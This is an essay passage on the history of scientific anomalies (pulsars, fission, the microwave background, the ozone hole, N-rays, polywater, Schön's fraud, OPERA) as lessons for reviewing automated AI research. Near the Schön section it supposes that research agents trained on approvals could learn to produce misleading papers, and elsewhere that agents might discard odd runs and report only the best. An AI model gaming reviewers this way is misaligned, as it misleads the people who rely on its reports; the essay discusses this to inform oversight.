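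Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, thought the pulses must be man-made. Bell Burnell calls this a sensible reaction and says she was too ignorant to see why a star couldn't produce them. But the source returned to the same place about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do, so ordinary interference was unlikely. The team considered radar echoes from the Moon, satellites in odd orbits and a large metal building beside the telescope. Two colleagues then picked up the pulses with a different telescope, which ruled out a fault in the instrument. Another colleague measured how the signal had spread out on its way through space and placed the source outside the solar system but inside the galaxy.

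That left the possibility of another civilisation. Hewish looked for the changes in timing that a transmitter on an orbiting planet would cause, and found only those due to the Earth's motion. Just before Christmas, Bell found more scruff in a different part of the sky, with pulses 1.2 seconds apart. Two civilisations were unlikely to be signalling to the Earth at the same time on the same improbable frequency.

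The team sent its paper to *Nature* at the end of January 1968. As Bell Burnell told *Sky & Telescope*, the team reasoned that the source had to be small because the pulses were so brief, and had to have great reserves of energy because they were so regular. It was therefore probably either a white dwarf or a neutron star. At the seminar where Hewish announced the results, the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who had just heard of the objects for the first time, correctly said that they must be remnants of supernovae. Later that year, astronomers found a pulsar flashing 30 times a second in the Crab Nebula, which is the remains of a supernova. That was too fast for a white dwarf and pointed to a spinning neutron star.

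### Finding that something is, and what it is

Kuhn argues that discovering a new kind of phenomenon involves "recognizing both that something is and what it is". The two recognitions can happen years apart and to different people, so there may be no answer to who discovered something, or when. His main example is oxygen. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston, a substance that chemists then used to explain burning. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main parts of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

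The gap between the two kinds of recognition varies widely in the four cases.

| Finding | Time to show that it was real | Further time to learn what it was |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 7 weeks | About 17 years |
| Penicillin | Less than a year | About 11 years, until tests in mice showed its value as a drug |
| Microwave background | Almost a year | About a year, until measurements at other wavelengths fitted the theory |
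| Pulsars | About 5 months | Less than a year |

Kuhn adds that people can recognise in an instant both that something exists and what it is only if they already have all the concepts they need, in which case the phenomenon is not of a new sort. This fits the case of José Penadés, whose team had already reached the answer that Co-Scientist gave him. The speed of his recognition is therefore weak evidence of how he would have judged a correct idea he had never considered.

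People can also fail to see that anything is unusual. Kuhn describes an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed playing cards to people, with a few of the cards altered, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people almost always named an altered card as a normal one without hesitating. With longer exposures they began to feel that something was wrong, and most eventually worked out what it was. But even at forty times the exposure people needed for normal cards, they still misidentified more than 10% of the altered ones. Someone skimming twenty summaries in an afternoon is probably more like the people who saw the cards briefly, and could mistake an unusual result for a normal one.

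### Preparation and luck

Louis Pasteur said in 1854 that, in observation, chance favours only the prepared mind. In these four cases, being prepared meant knowing the apparatus and its ordinary results more than having the right theory. Wilson could predict the antenna's temperature by adding up the contributions of its parts, and Bell had learned what hundreds of feet of uninteresting chart looked like. Kuhn similarly writes that novelty usually appears only to someone "knowing with precision" what to expect.

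Expectations can also give researchers a reason to dismiss the anomaly. Hewish's knowledge of stars led him to think the pulses were man-made. Priestley and Lavoisier both used a standard test for the quality of air, which mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide. In this test, oxygen gave nearly the same result as ordinary air. Priestley saw the difference only much later, when he tried other proportions, partly by accident.

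The word "serendipity" originally covered both the luck and the skill. *The Prepared Mind*, an essay on automated laboratories, recounts that Horace Walpole coined it in 1754 for discoveries made "by accidents and sagacity" of things that people were not looking for. The sociologists Robert Merton and Elinor Barber traced the word's later history in *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity*, written in the 1950s but not published until 2002. Merton had earlier described a "serendipity pattern", in which researchers come across an unexpected, anomalous and "strategic" fact, one that bears on a more general theory. He thought that whether a fact is strategic depends mostly on what the observer brings to it. A mouldy plate was strategic for Fleming only because he had spent years looking for ways to kill bacteria without harming the patient.

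Sand points out that preparation doesn't explain why Fleming, rather than an equally skilled bacteriologist, made the discovery. To make it, he needed the right mould and cool weather followed by warm weather while he was away.

Ohid Yaqub's *Serendipity* (2018), which draws on Merton's archives, separates four types of serendipity by what researchers were looking for and what they found. In the Walpolian type, they look for one thing and find another. In the Mertonian type, they solve the problem they set out to solve, but by an unexpected route. In the other two types, they have no definite target. A Bushian discovery solves an existing problem, and a Stephanian one solves a problem that comes up later. Yaqub also describes four mechanisms, in which the discovery depends on a theory, an observer, an error or a network of people.

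The mechanisms are more useful for thinking about selection. Fleming's discovery owed a lot to error, Bell's to an observer, and the explanation of the microwave background to a network. Someone who reads finished work can take part in a network and can supply a theory, but the accident at the bench and the observer's noticing it both happen before there is anything to read. *Initiating and Replicating the Observations of Interactional Properties by User Studies* (2025), a work in French, concludes from the taxonomy that heavier pressure on research and tighter framing of it leave fewer openings for serendipity.

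### Surprises in working laboratories

Anomalies are routine in everyday laboratory work, although famous discoveries make them seem rare. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 of these meetings, which covered 417 results from 165 experiments. More than half of the results, 223, were inconsistent with the scientists' predictions.

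The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 surprises, suspecting a wrong incubation temperature, for example, and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27. They then followed up 154 of the surprises, and 84 of those 154 occurred again. For these 84, the scientists gave 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones. Since only 27 results had a theoretical explanation at first, the scientists must have changed their minds about at least 24 of the 51.

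The scientists had good reason to blame the method first. In interviews, they seemed well aware of how often methods go wrong, which means that few surprising results are real effects. One surprising result is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, but getting it a second or third time can be much stronger evidence, especially if the scientists have changed the procedure in between. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI research, where most of the surprising results it collects were problems that researchers had to fix before running the experiment again.

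Fugelsang and colleagues counted explanations but did not establish which were correct. The scientists did not follow up the other 69 surprises, so some of those may have been real effects. In a second study, 32 people judged whether a pill caused happiness, given a theory about how it worked and a series of cases. At first they gave less weight to evidence that conflicted with the theory. Like the scientists, they needed to see the surprising evidence repeatedly, and by the fortieth case their bias had shrunk considerably.

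### Why the famous cases can mislead

All four stories are well known because they ended well. If Bell's source had never come back, she would have wasted weeks of her time as a student recording receiver noise, and nobody would tell the story. In the laboratories Dunbar studied, 70 of the 154 surprises that scientists followed up did not recur. The famous cases can suggest what recognition requires, but they can't show how often equally well-prepared people pursue an error, because they include no false alarms.

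The stories have also become tidier as people told them. Röntgen begins his paper by describing the apparatus and never mentions noticing the glow by accident. Fleming left the discarded plate out of his Nobel lecture. Bell Burnell warned her audience that she found it difficult to remember everything accurately after eight or nine years. The National Radio Astronomy Observatory's *Tick Tock, Pulsating Star* dates her noticing the scruff to 6 August 1967, although by her own account it would have been mid-August at the earliest. After the discovery became public, press photographers had her pose with bogus records.

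Isaac Wink, a research data librarian at the University of Kentucky, sees the same tidying in published research generally. He uses the biologist François Jacob's term "night science" for the wandering, mostly fruitless work that scientists leave out of their papers. Anyone who judges research from papers alone therefore misses much of the evidence about whether the researchers ruled out error.

### Five conditions, and what a reader has

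With those cautions, the cases suggest five conditions for recognising an unexpected result:

1. a precise expectation of what the result should have been
2. sight of the raw record, before anyone has cleaned or summarised it
3. enough command of the method to rule out error
4. freedom to follow up, including time for work that may lead nowhere
5. contact with a theory that says what the thing is

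Nobody in these stories met all five alone. Röntgen lacked a theory, as did Penzias and Wilson until Burke helped them. Fleming had most of what he needed to show that penicillin was real, but not the chemistry to turn it into a drug. Bell had the raw charts and a good sense of what they should look like, but needed colleagues and a second telescope to rule out error.

A person who reads only finished reports is in a much weaker position on the first three. An expert will have some expectation, but rarely one as exact as 3.3 kelvin, and the report usually presents the result with a reason to expect it. The reader also lacks the raw record, which can make a large difference, at least for a machine. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found that an AI auditor looking for flaws in machine-made research was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and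 74% with the logs and code as well. Readers may also know the method well in general without knowing how this particular experiment could have gone wrong, and they can't take the equipment apart to check, as Penzias and Wilson could with their antenna.

How freely a reader can follow up on a result depends on how the selection process is set up. A reader who can order new experiments has some freedom to do this, but reading twenty summaries a day leaves little time to investigate something like noise in a receiver for weeks.

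Readers do best on the fifth condition, where the cases support selection. Burke never handled the antenna, but a brief mention of unexplained noise was enough for him to point Penzias to Princeton. Hoyle interpreted pulsars after a single seminar. Florey and Chain found penicillin in the literature nearly ten years after Fleming published. But all of them relied on someone else to notice the anomaly, take it seriously and report it while it was still unexplained. Florey and Chain also needed a sample of the mould, which Fleming had kept. If research agents discard their odd runs and summarise only the best ones, even a reader with Chain's knowledge will have neither a report of the anomaly nor the material needed to study it.

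## Why did competent scientists miss discoveries in their own data?

Other scientists made X-ray pictures years before Röntgen and detected the microwave background years before Penzias and Wilson, but they didn't realise what they had found. Similarly, several of the best laboratories in Europe produced nuclear fission for more than four years before anyone recognised it.

### Splitting uranium without noticing

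In 1934 the heaviest known element was uranium, which has atomic number 92, meaning 92 protons in its nucleus. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome hoped to make element 93 by bombarding uranium with neutrons, and got a confusing mixture of radioactive substances. *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92* (Fermi, 1934) describes how the group tried to identify one that lost half its radioactivity every 13 minutes. They added known elements to the solution, separated them chemically and checked whether the 13-minute radioactivity went with them. This ruled out uranium and most of the elements down to lead, number 82. Fermi suggested that the substance might be element 93, but thought it too early to be definite.

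The group didn't test for anything lighter than lead. Physicists believed that the largest thing a neutron could knock out of a nucleus was an alpha particle, which contains two protons. But some of the uranium nuclei were splitting into two much lighter nuclei, and these fragments produced most of the new radioactivity.

Within months, the German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that Fermi had not ruled out the lighter elements, and suggested that the nucleus might be breaking into several large pieces. Segrè, who belonged to Fermi's group, recalls in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) that the groups working on uranium in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew her article. None of them acted on it. Noddack didn't try the experiment either, though Segrè thinks it would have been quite easy.

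Scientists had reasons to ignore Noddack. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) reports that, on the theory of the time, uranium was 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split in half as to emit an alpha particle. Noddack and her husband had also wrongly claimed to have discovered element 43, and Segrè later suggested that this made people suspicious of her. Chemists expected element 93 to behave like rhenium. One of the fragments of split uranium, now called technetium, does behave like rhenium, so the experiments seemed to confirm their expectation. Meitner's biographer Ruth Lewin Sime argues in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission* (Physics Today, 2015) that physicists had no pressing reason to question their own ideas while leading chemists were certain they had found elements beyond uranium.

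Researchers kept missing evidence that uranium nuclei were splitting. Fermi's group looked for alpha particles from bombarded uranium, and covered the sample with thin aluminium foil to block the ones that uranium emits anyway. The foil also stopped the fragments, which would have caused large electrical pulses in the detector. Segrè heard that a group in Zurich saw such pulses but blamed the equipment. In 1936 Fritz Strassmann, a chemist in Berlin, reported signs of barium (element 56), and the physicist Lise Meitner told him to throw the results away. In Paris, Irène Curie and Pavel Savitch studied a substance that behaved like lanthanum (element 57). By July 1938 they had concluded that it had all the properties of lanthanum, except that they could apparently separate the two. Segrè thinks their sample may also have contained yttrium, another fragment, and that this was what they separated.

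Otto Hahn, who worked with Strassmann and Meitner, believed the Paris chemistry was wrong and set out to repeat some of it. That autumn he and Strassmann thought they had found radium, element 88. Meitner, who was of Jewish descent and had fled to Sweden in the summer, doubted the result and urged them to test it more thoroughly.

Radium and barium are chemically very similar, but when barium bromide crystallises in stages, any radium in the solution becomes more concentrated in some of the crystals. Hahn and Strassmann's "radium" stayed evenly spread. They repeated the procedure with genuine radium, which became concentrated as usual, and then with a mixture of the two, in which only the genuine radium became concentrated. In *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, Hahn and Strassmann (1939) concluded that as chemists they ought to call the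 substance barium, but as "nuclear chemists" they could not yet bring themselves to take "such a drastic step".

Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch found an explanation over Christmas. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939), they compare a heavy nucleus to a drop of liquid. The electrical charge of the protons works against the surface tension that holds the nucleus together, so the energy added by a neutron can split it in two. Within about two weeks, Frisch had detected the large pulses that the foil had hidden in Rome.

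The laboratories lacked the fifth condition for recognition, a theory that could explain what they were seeing. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent described this situation in 1972, calling a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects it to what scientists generally accept. Noddack's suggestion fits this definition well, since she offered no mechanism. The sociologist Bernard Barber had put more of the blame on scientists, arguing in a 1961 article that they often resist discoveries for reasons such as their existing theories or the discoverer's standing or specialism. His account fits the doubts about Noddack's reputation, and perhaps also a physicist's dismissal of a chemist's barium result.

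Stent's idea explains why nobody believed Noddack, but not why nobody checked her claim. Pearson points out that Frisch's experiment would have been no harder in 1935 than in 1939, and researchers could have done it just to prove her wrong. A reviewer who finds a claim incredible can still ask for an inexpensive test of it.

### Two coins on a photographic plate

On 22 February 1890 the physicist Arthur Goodspeed and the photographer William Jennings were working with a discharge tube at the University of Pennsylvania. Two coins happened to be lying on a photographic plate nearby. When Jennings developed the plates, he found two discs he couldn't explain. Goodspeed forgot about them until he heard of Röntgen's discovery almost six years later, according to the university's news site, Penn Today. He then realised the discs were X-ray shadows of the coins, and he and Jennings publicly declined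 any credit.

They had the plate and could see something was odd about it, but they didn't meet the fourth condition, which was to follow it up. Röntgen spent seven weeks investigating his glowing screen. Goodspeed later regretted that they had let the matter drop.

A similar story concerns William Crookes, the British scientist after whom one type of discharge tube is named. He reportedly found that plates stored near his tubes had fogged, and complained to the manufacturer. The story may have been embellished, but if it is true, Crookes assumed the plates were defective without testing that assumption. Storing some plates in another room might have shown that the tubes were responsible.

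### The temperature of space

In 1941 the Canadian astronomer Andrew McKellar estimated the temperature of space from the light of a star. Molecules of cyanogen, a compound of carbon and nitrogen, absorb slightly different wavelengths of starlight depending on how they rotate. If space were completely cold, the cyanogen between the stars would be at rest, but some of it was rotating, as it would in surroundings at about 2.3 kelvin. *Alternative Explanations of the Cosmic Microwave Background* (2017) recounts how later studies confirmed that the microwave background sets these molecules rotating.

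McKellar had no theory that would have made the number important. Gerhard Herzberg, who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote that it had "only a very restricted meaning", as *A Century of Cosmology* reports. By the end of the 1940s, George Gamow and his colleagues had a theory that made it important, in which the early universe was hot. The astronomer Fred Hoyle saw that McKellar's figure was relevant to Gamow's theory, but he used it against Gamow, arguing that a hot beginning would have left space much warmer than 2.3 kelvin. He overlooked published calculations that were compatible with McKellar's result. His preference for a rival theory may have led him to the wrong conclusion.

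Twenty years after McKellar, Edward Ohm of Bell Laboratories found that a horn antenna was 3.3 kelvin warmer than he could explain. *The Beginning and Evolution of the Universe* (2007) attributes the difference to the microwave background. Ohm could not meet the third condition, ruling out error, because the excess was within his measurement uncertainty. Penzias and Wilson later removed that doubt on the same antenna with their helium-cooled reference source.

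The Soviet physicists Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov knew Gamow's theory, had worked out that the leftover radiation would stand out at radio wavelengths, and had read Ohm's paper. But they misunderstood it and concluded that the excess Ohm had found came from the atmosphere, according to *The exploration of the unknown* (2009). Their colleague Yakov Zel'dovich took the same paper to mean that any background must be colder than 1 kelvin.

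This case weakens the hope that well-informed readers will recognise what the experimenters missed. Burke did so for Penzias, but Penzias was puzzled by the noise and had already ruled out most other causes when he told Burke about it. The Soviet physicists had only a written report by an engineer who had not pointed out that the excess was unexplained.

### The ozone hole and the flagged readings

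NASA's software marked very low satellite readings of ozone over Antarctica as possible errors but kept them, contrary to a popular story that NASA missed the ozone hole because the software threw the evidence away. Bhartia and McPeters explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the software estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles. The profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units, which measure the thickness of the ozone layer. The software could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged readings below 180 units. McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team, defends the threshold in a letter printed in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). He writes that nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983.

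In mid-1984, when the team processed the readings for October 1983, the number of flags suddenly rose. The scientists looked for a fault in the satellite and then compared its readings with those from the South Pole, the only suitable ground station whose data they had. The station's readings were about 300 units where the satellite's were below 180. The station's operators had used the wrong wavelengths, so its figures were wrong, but the team had no way of knowing this and became wary of its own data. Correct readings from the station in October 1984 agreed with the satellite's. That December the team submitted a summary of the finding to a conference the following August.

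The British Antarctic Survey published first. It had ozone measurements from its Halley station going back to 1956, and a young physicist, Jonathan Shanklin, had the job of checking a large backlog of them. For an open day, he compared a recent year with older ones to reassure the public that nothing had changed. But the spring values had been falling since the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ozone layer over Halley was about a third thinner than in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the decline in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* and proposed that chlorine was the cause.

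As the popular story has it, the software set the low readings aside and the British team published before NASA. Contrary to that story, the software did not delete the readings, and someone at NASA apparently noticed them before the British paper came out. McPeters traces the myth to a colleague's mistaken answer on a television programme.

NASA's scientists have an interest in this version, and Joseph Farman, who led the British team, remembered it differently. He said in an oral history interview that NASA had flagged about 70% of one October's readings while nobody was looking at them. But the conference summary predates the British paper by five months, which is good evidence that the NASA team had found the low values independently.

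The condition that failed was again ruling out error. The team did the right check but, unusually, the data they checked against were wrong. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, blames poor communication more than excessive trust in algorithms. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley. His letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone passed it on to the right team, which had not yet processed the data anyway.

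### Why misses are hard to see

NASA's scientists could go back to the low readings because the software had only flagged them. In the Fermi group's experiment, the foil stopped the fragments before they reached the detector, so the notebooks contained only a negative result, and no reviewer could have found fission in them. Whether a filter flags or discards results matters in automated research too, because a person can't select a result that has already been deleted.

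People are also less likely to discover misses than false alarms. If someone endorses a flawed result, others may try to build on it and find that it doesn't work, but usually nobody does any more work on a rejected result, so the mistake of rejecting a sound one goes unnoticed.

The careful reviewer from the earlier table shows how lopsided this is. Anyone who follows up all the endorsed outputs will eventually find the 180 false alarms. The 20 misses are scattered among 740 rejected outputs, about 97% of which are flawed, so there is little incentive to search through them. Reviewers who hear only about their false alarms will probably become stricter over time, and they won't see the additional misses this causes.

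Researchers have tried to measure one kind of miss, the "sleeping beauty", a published paper that almost nobody cites for years and that then becomes influential. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Ke and colleagues (2015) score a paper higher the further its yearly citations fall below a straight line drawn from its count in the year of publication to its count in its best year. Across 22 million papers, they found that delayed recognition is a matter of degree and not especially rare. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, Van Raan (2015) reports that the chance of an almost uncited paper ever being noticed falls rapidly the longer the neglect lasts.

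These studies can count only the papers that somebody eventually noticed. In citation records, a valuable paper that nobody notices looks the same as a worthless one, and a result that nobody wrote up doesn't appear.

### Would someone else have found it?

A missed discovery might not matter much if somebody else soon makes it. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the 1960s that several scientists normally make the same discovery independently. The discovery of the ozone hole supports this view. Shigeru Chubachi had already reported low ozone values from a Japanese Antarctic station at a conference in 1984, though few people noticed. Schmidt thinks that if the British team had not published, NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would soon have done so.

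But these cases can't show that most misses are corrected. Historians can identify a miss only after someone has made the discovery, so any list of famous misses will include only corrected ones. Correction took almost six years for X-rays, more than four for fission, and, counting from McKellar's estimate, 24 for the microwave background.

Having many researchers helps less if they share the same assumptions. The groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris competed and used different chemistry, but they all believed that uranium could not split, so they all misread the evidence. This problem could be worse in automated research. If many laboratories use the same few AI models to run experiments and filter results, they may all discard the same kinds of anomaly.

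Even a temporary miss can be serious when the result is a warning. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits the chemicals that destroy ozone. According to the British research funder UKRI, the consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2015 that the treaty would have come five to ten years later without the British team's discovery. Schmidt expects another group's discovery would have had a similar effect on the negotiations. Bhartia and McPeters doubt that the ozone hole directly influenced the signing, though they think it helped people accept the treaty's demands. NASA had already submitted its findings, so a five-year delay seems unlikely if only the British paper had been missing. Such a delay is more plausible if every group had dismissed its low readings as errors.

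Delay isn't always harmful. Pearson notes that if physicists had recognised fission even two years earlier, the Second World War might have become nuclear sooner, or fear of nuclear weapons might have prevented the war. But the scientists who overlooked the evidence weren't weighing these consequences.

Rediscovery also depends on someone else having a reason to look. Uranium was a famous puzzle, and several countries were measuring Antarctic ozone. But an AI agent that runs a thousand variations on a narrow question may produce an anomaly that no other group has a reason to look for.

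## Why have experts endorsed results that were false?

Scientists have also accepted discoveries that turned out to be false. One of the best documented is N-rays, a supposed kind of radiation. About a hundred scientists wrote about N-rays before nearly everyone agreed that they did not exist.

### Rays that only some people could see

René Blondlot, who announced the rays in 1903, was a 53-year-old physicist at the University of Nancy with two prizes from the Paris Academy of Sciences. He had been testing whether X-rays are polarised, meaning that they vibrate in a preferred direction. He placed a tiny electric spark near an X-ray tube and turned the spark to different angles, because polarised rays should brighten it more at some angles. Martins, in *Os "Raios N" de René Blondlot*, finds nothing strange in this plan, since another physicist had already used sparks to study radio waves.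 The spark did brighten more at some angles, as Blondlot had hoped. Within weeks, though, he decided that some other radiation was brightening it, and he named the new rays after Nancy.

Nearly every test for N-rays required someone in a dark room to judge whether a very faint light had become slightly brighter. The light might be a spark, a dimly lit piece of paper or a screen coated with calcium sulphide, which glows for a while after exposure to sunlight. *Pathological Science* (1968), the transcript of a 1953 talk by the American chemist Irving Langmuir, reports that Blondlot told observers not to look straight at the light.

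Research on N-rays grew quickly. *René Blondlot et les rayons N* (Bloch, 1986) counts 26 papers by Blondlot and nearly 300 by about a hundred other researchers in three years, though The Spectator (1907) gave a total of only 176. Augustin Charpentier, Blondlot's colleague at Nancy, reported that the human body gave off N-rays, and that the brain gave off more of them when it was active. Blondlot reported detecting them from a bent cane and a knife blade taken from an ancient tomb.

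These observers relied on the same method and usually knew when the rays were supposed to be reaching the screen, so their reports were much weaker evidence than a hundred independent confirmations would have been. Someone who expects a faint light to brighten may see it brighten whether or not the rays exist. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and multiplying a hundred ratios of 1 still gives 1.

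In one of Blondlot's tests, an observer moved a hand in front of a dimly lit sheet of paper, and could supposedly see the hand better when N-rays fell on the paper. The German physicist Ernst Pringsheim found that people who didn't know where the paper was could "see" their hand just as well when it was behind the paper, because they knew where their own hand was.

Even sceptical experimenters could come close to confirming N-rays. In *An Investigation of N-Rays*, Ramsey and Haseman describe weeks of failure in Indiana, after which the spark suddenly began to dim whenever they swung a lead screen in front of the source and brighten when they swung it away, as Blondlot's work predicted. If they had stopped then, they might have published another confirmation, but they altered the apparatus a little and got the opposite result. The weight of the moving screen was tilting the table slightly,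 which disturbed the device that drove the spark. Pressing anywhere on the table had the same effect.

Ramsey and Haseman did not reject N-rays, even though all their other results were negative. They could not believe that men with worldwide reputations would rush to publish without being certain.

### Wood's visit to Nancy

In September 1904 Robert Wood, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, went to see the n-ray experiments. Hines reprints the letter Wood then sent to *Nature* in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*. Wood could not see any of the effects, and his hosts told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. So he asked them to watch the screen and say when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They never got it right, and they reported changes while his hand was still.

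Next they showed Wood an aluminium prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. An observer moved a thin phosphorescent line through the spectrum and located its bright bands to within a tenth of a millimetre. This surprised Wood, because the slit that let the rays in was 2 or 3 millimetres wide. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the observer went on finding the bands in the same places.

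Wood also asked the experimenter and an assistant to work out from the screen which way round he had placed the prism. They got it wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Finally, he tested a steel file that was supposed to help an observer see a dim clock face more clearly. He secretly replaced it with a piece of wood of the same size, and the observer still said the clock became clearer.

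Three trials are few, and someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight. But a person who could use N-rays to measure a tenth of a millimetre should have got all three right.

Blondlot's best evidence was a set of photographs, which seemed not to depend on the observer's eyesight. Each pair of images, one with the rays and one without, was built up from alternating five-second exposures. The experimenter moved the plate by hand and knew which image was which, so holding it a fraction of a second longer on one side could have produced the difference. Wood proposed a better version with two screens that looked identical, one containing dry paper, which N-rays could supposedly pass through, and the other wet paper, which they supposedly could not. One person would choose the screen and keep a record, while another took a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was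 in place.

If a coin toss decided the screen each time, all twelve photographs would match the right screens by luck once in 4,096 attempts. A single success would therefore have been better evidence than the hundreds of papers, and Wood thought the work would take a day. When the journal *Revue scientifique* later proposed a similar test with sealed boxes, Blondlot declined, saying the phenomena were too delicate.

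Langmuir says that Wood's letter ruined Blondlot's reputation. Martins gives it less credit because French scientists were already attacking N-rays by the middle of 1904, and argues that the evidence at the time was not enough to conclude that the rays did not exist. This is narrowly true, because Wood had shown only that the people he tested couldn't detect the rays, but their claimed ability to detect them was the only reason anyone had for believing in them.

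### The assistant's chair

Langmuir ran a blind test in 1929, and it nearly failed for a trivial reason. Bergen Davis and A. H. Barnes of Columbia University believed that electrons would attach to alpha particles if a voltage gave them exactly the right speed. They expected a change of a hundredth of a volt to eliminate the effect. Barnes sat in a dark room counting faint flashes on a screen while an assistant named Hull set the voltage.

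Langmuir wrote out a sequence for Hull to follow in switching the voltage on and off without telling Barnes. At first, Barnes's counts agreed with the voltages. But when the voltage was off, Hull had nothing to adjust and sat back in his chair, where Barnes could see him. Langmuir then asked Hull to look equally busy whatever the setting. About half of the next twelve readings were right, which is what guessing would produce.

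Barnes immediately suggested that gas had got into the tube. Langmuir was sure that both men were honest, and Davis was so confident that he presented the work to the National Academy of Sciences anyway. In 1931 Davis and Barnes reported that they could no longer reproduce the effect and that the power of suggestion might have influenced the counts. They had been confident partly because the results matched Niels Bohr's theory of the atom so well. But to save time, they had taken to calculating where the theory predicted the effect would be and looking for it there, so they were unlikely to find a result that contradicted the theory.

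### Polywater

Polywater was a real liquid that chemists misidentified. In the early 1960s the Soviet scientist Nikolai Fedyakin found that water vapour condensed into an odd liquid inside very narrow glass tubes. Boris Deryagin, a leading chemist in Moscow, took over the research and reported that the liquid was about 40% denser than water, much thicker, and hard to boil or freeze. In 1969 Ellis Lippincott and colleagues in the United States published an infrared spectrum that matched no substance they knew. They proposed that the water molecules had joined into a polymer, and hundreds of papers followed.

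The tubes produced so little liquid that thorough chemical analysis was difficult, but chemists who managed it often found sodium, silicon and other impurities. Denis Rousseau of Bell Laboratories suspected sweat, so he played handball, collected his own and measured its spectrum, which looked very much like polywater's. Deryagin maintained for some time that his own samples were clean, but accepted in 1973 that impurities explained the strange properties.

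The infrared instruments worked well, so measuring polywater more precisely would not have corrected the mistake. Chemists needed to compare it with dirty water. The A-Lab team made a similar mistake decades later.

### Data that looked the way people hoped

Jan Hendrik Schön was a young German physicist at Bell Laboratories who claimed to make electronic devices from organic materials. Between 2000 and 2002 he became famous for results that included a plastic superconductor, an organic laser and a transistor made from a single molecule. At his peak he published a paper about every eight days, and *Science* and *Nature* accepted many of them. According to Times Higher Education, some scientists thought he was certain to win a Nobel prize.

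Schön's results seemed plausible to reviewers. Physicists had hoped for years that organic materials could do much of what silicon does, and a single-molecule transistor was the natural end of decades of shrinking components. His graphs were clean, and his curves had the shapes that theory predicted. He later admitted replacing some measurements with curves calculated from equations. He said he did this to give a more convincing picture of behaviour he had really observed. A reviewer who checked such a curve against the theory was therefore comparing the theory with itself. The journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich, who wrote a book about the case, found that Schön also listened to what colleagues and reviewers expected and then presented data to match.

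Other groups tried and failed to reproduce the devices. Many blamed their own technique, much as Ramsey and Haseman had deferred to the French physicists.

Schön was eventually caught because his data were too perfect and, as Physics World reports, because different experiments had identical noise. Noise is the small random variation in a measurement, so two experiments should practically never share it. A reviewer with a single paper could not have seen the duplication, because finding it required comparing graphs from several papers. Reviewers also had little reason to look closely at the noise, and Schön had apparently taken less care over it than over the curves.

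Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct* reports that managers at Bell Laboratories had heard of problems in autumn 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness. Salon (2002) reports that when the duplicated figures were discovered the following spring, Schön called them a clerical error and offered substitutes. Management then asked a committee to examine the data and the possibility of misconduct (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*).

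The committee considered 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Schön had kept no laboratory notebooks and had erased his raw data. He alone had made the devices and taken the measurements, so his 19 co-authors had endorsed work they had not seen him do. *Science* retracted eight of his papers and the *Physical Review* journals six, according to EBSCO's *Inquiry Reveals That Physicist Jan Hendrik Schön Faked His Research*.

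Schön's case most resembles, of these cases, what optimisation pressure could do to automated research. His papers had the features that win approval, and their remaining flaws were ones reviewers did not check for. Schön knew he was inventing data, but if developers train research agents on approvals, the agents could learn to produce equally misleading papers without intending to deceive. Bell Laboratories dismissed Schön, but dismissing a culprit would not solve that problem.

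Schön's case may also make such papers seem easier to catch than they would be. He used the same noise in more than one graph, but a program can easily generate fresh noise for each. However, a laboratory can record everything its agents do, and nobody had such a record of Schön's work.

### An anomaly published as a problem

In 2011 OPERA, an experiment beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, produced a result that hardly any physicists believed. It timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, as they travelled about 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva. They seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team was confident in its equipment but suspected a mistake somewhere, according to Live Science's *Loose Cable Explains Faulty 'Faster-than-light' Neutrino Result*. After months of looking for one, the team published the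 measurement, offered no theory to explain it and asked other physicists to examine it.

The team had already guarded against wishful thinking. It developed its analysis using outdated calibrations, so nobody knew the result until the method was settled. In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter bursts of neutrinos, which ruled out one possible source of error, and the neutrinos again arrived early. But both runs used the same timing system, which had a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

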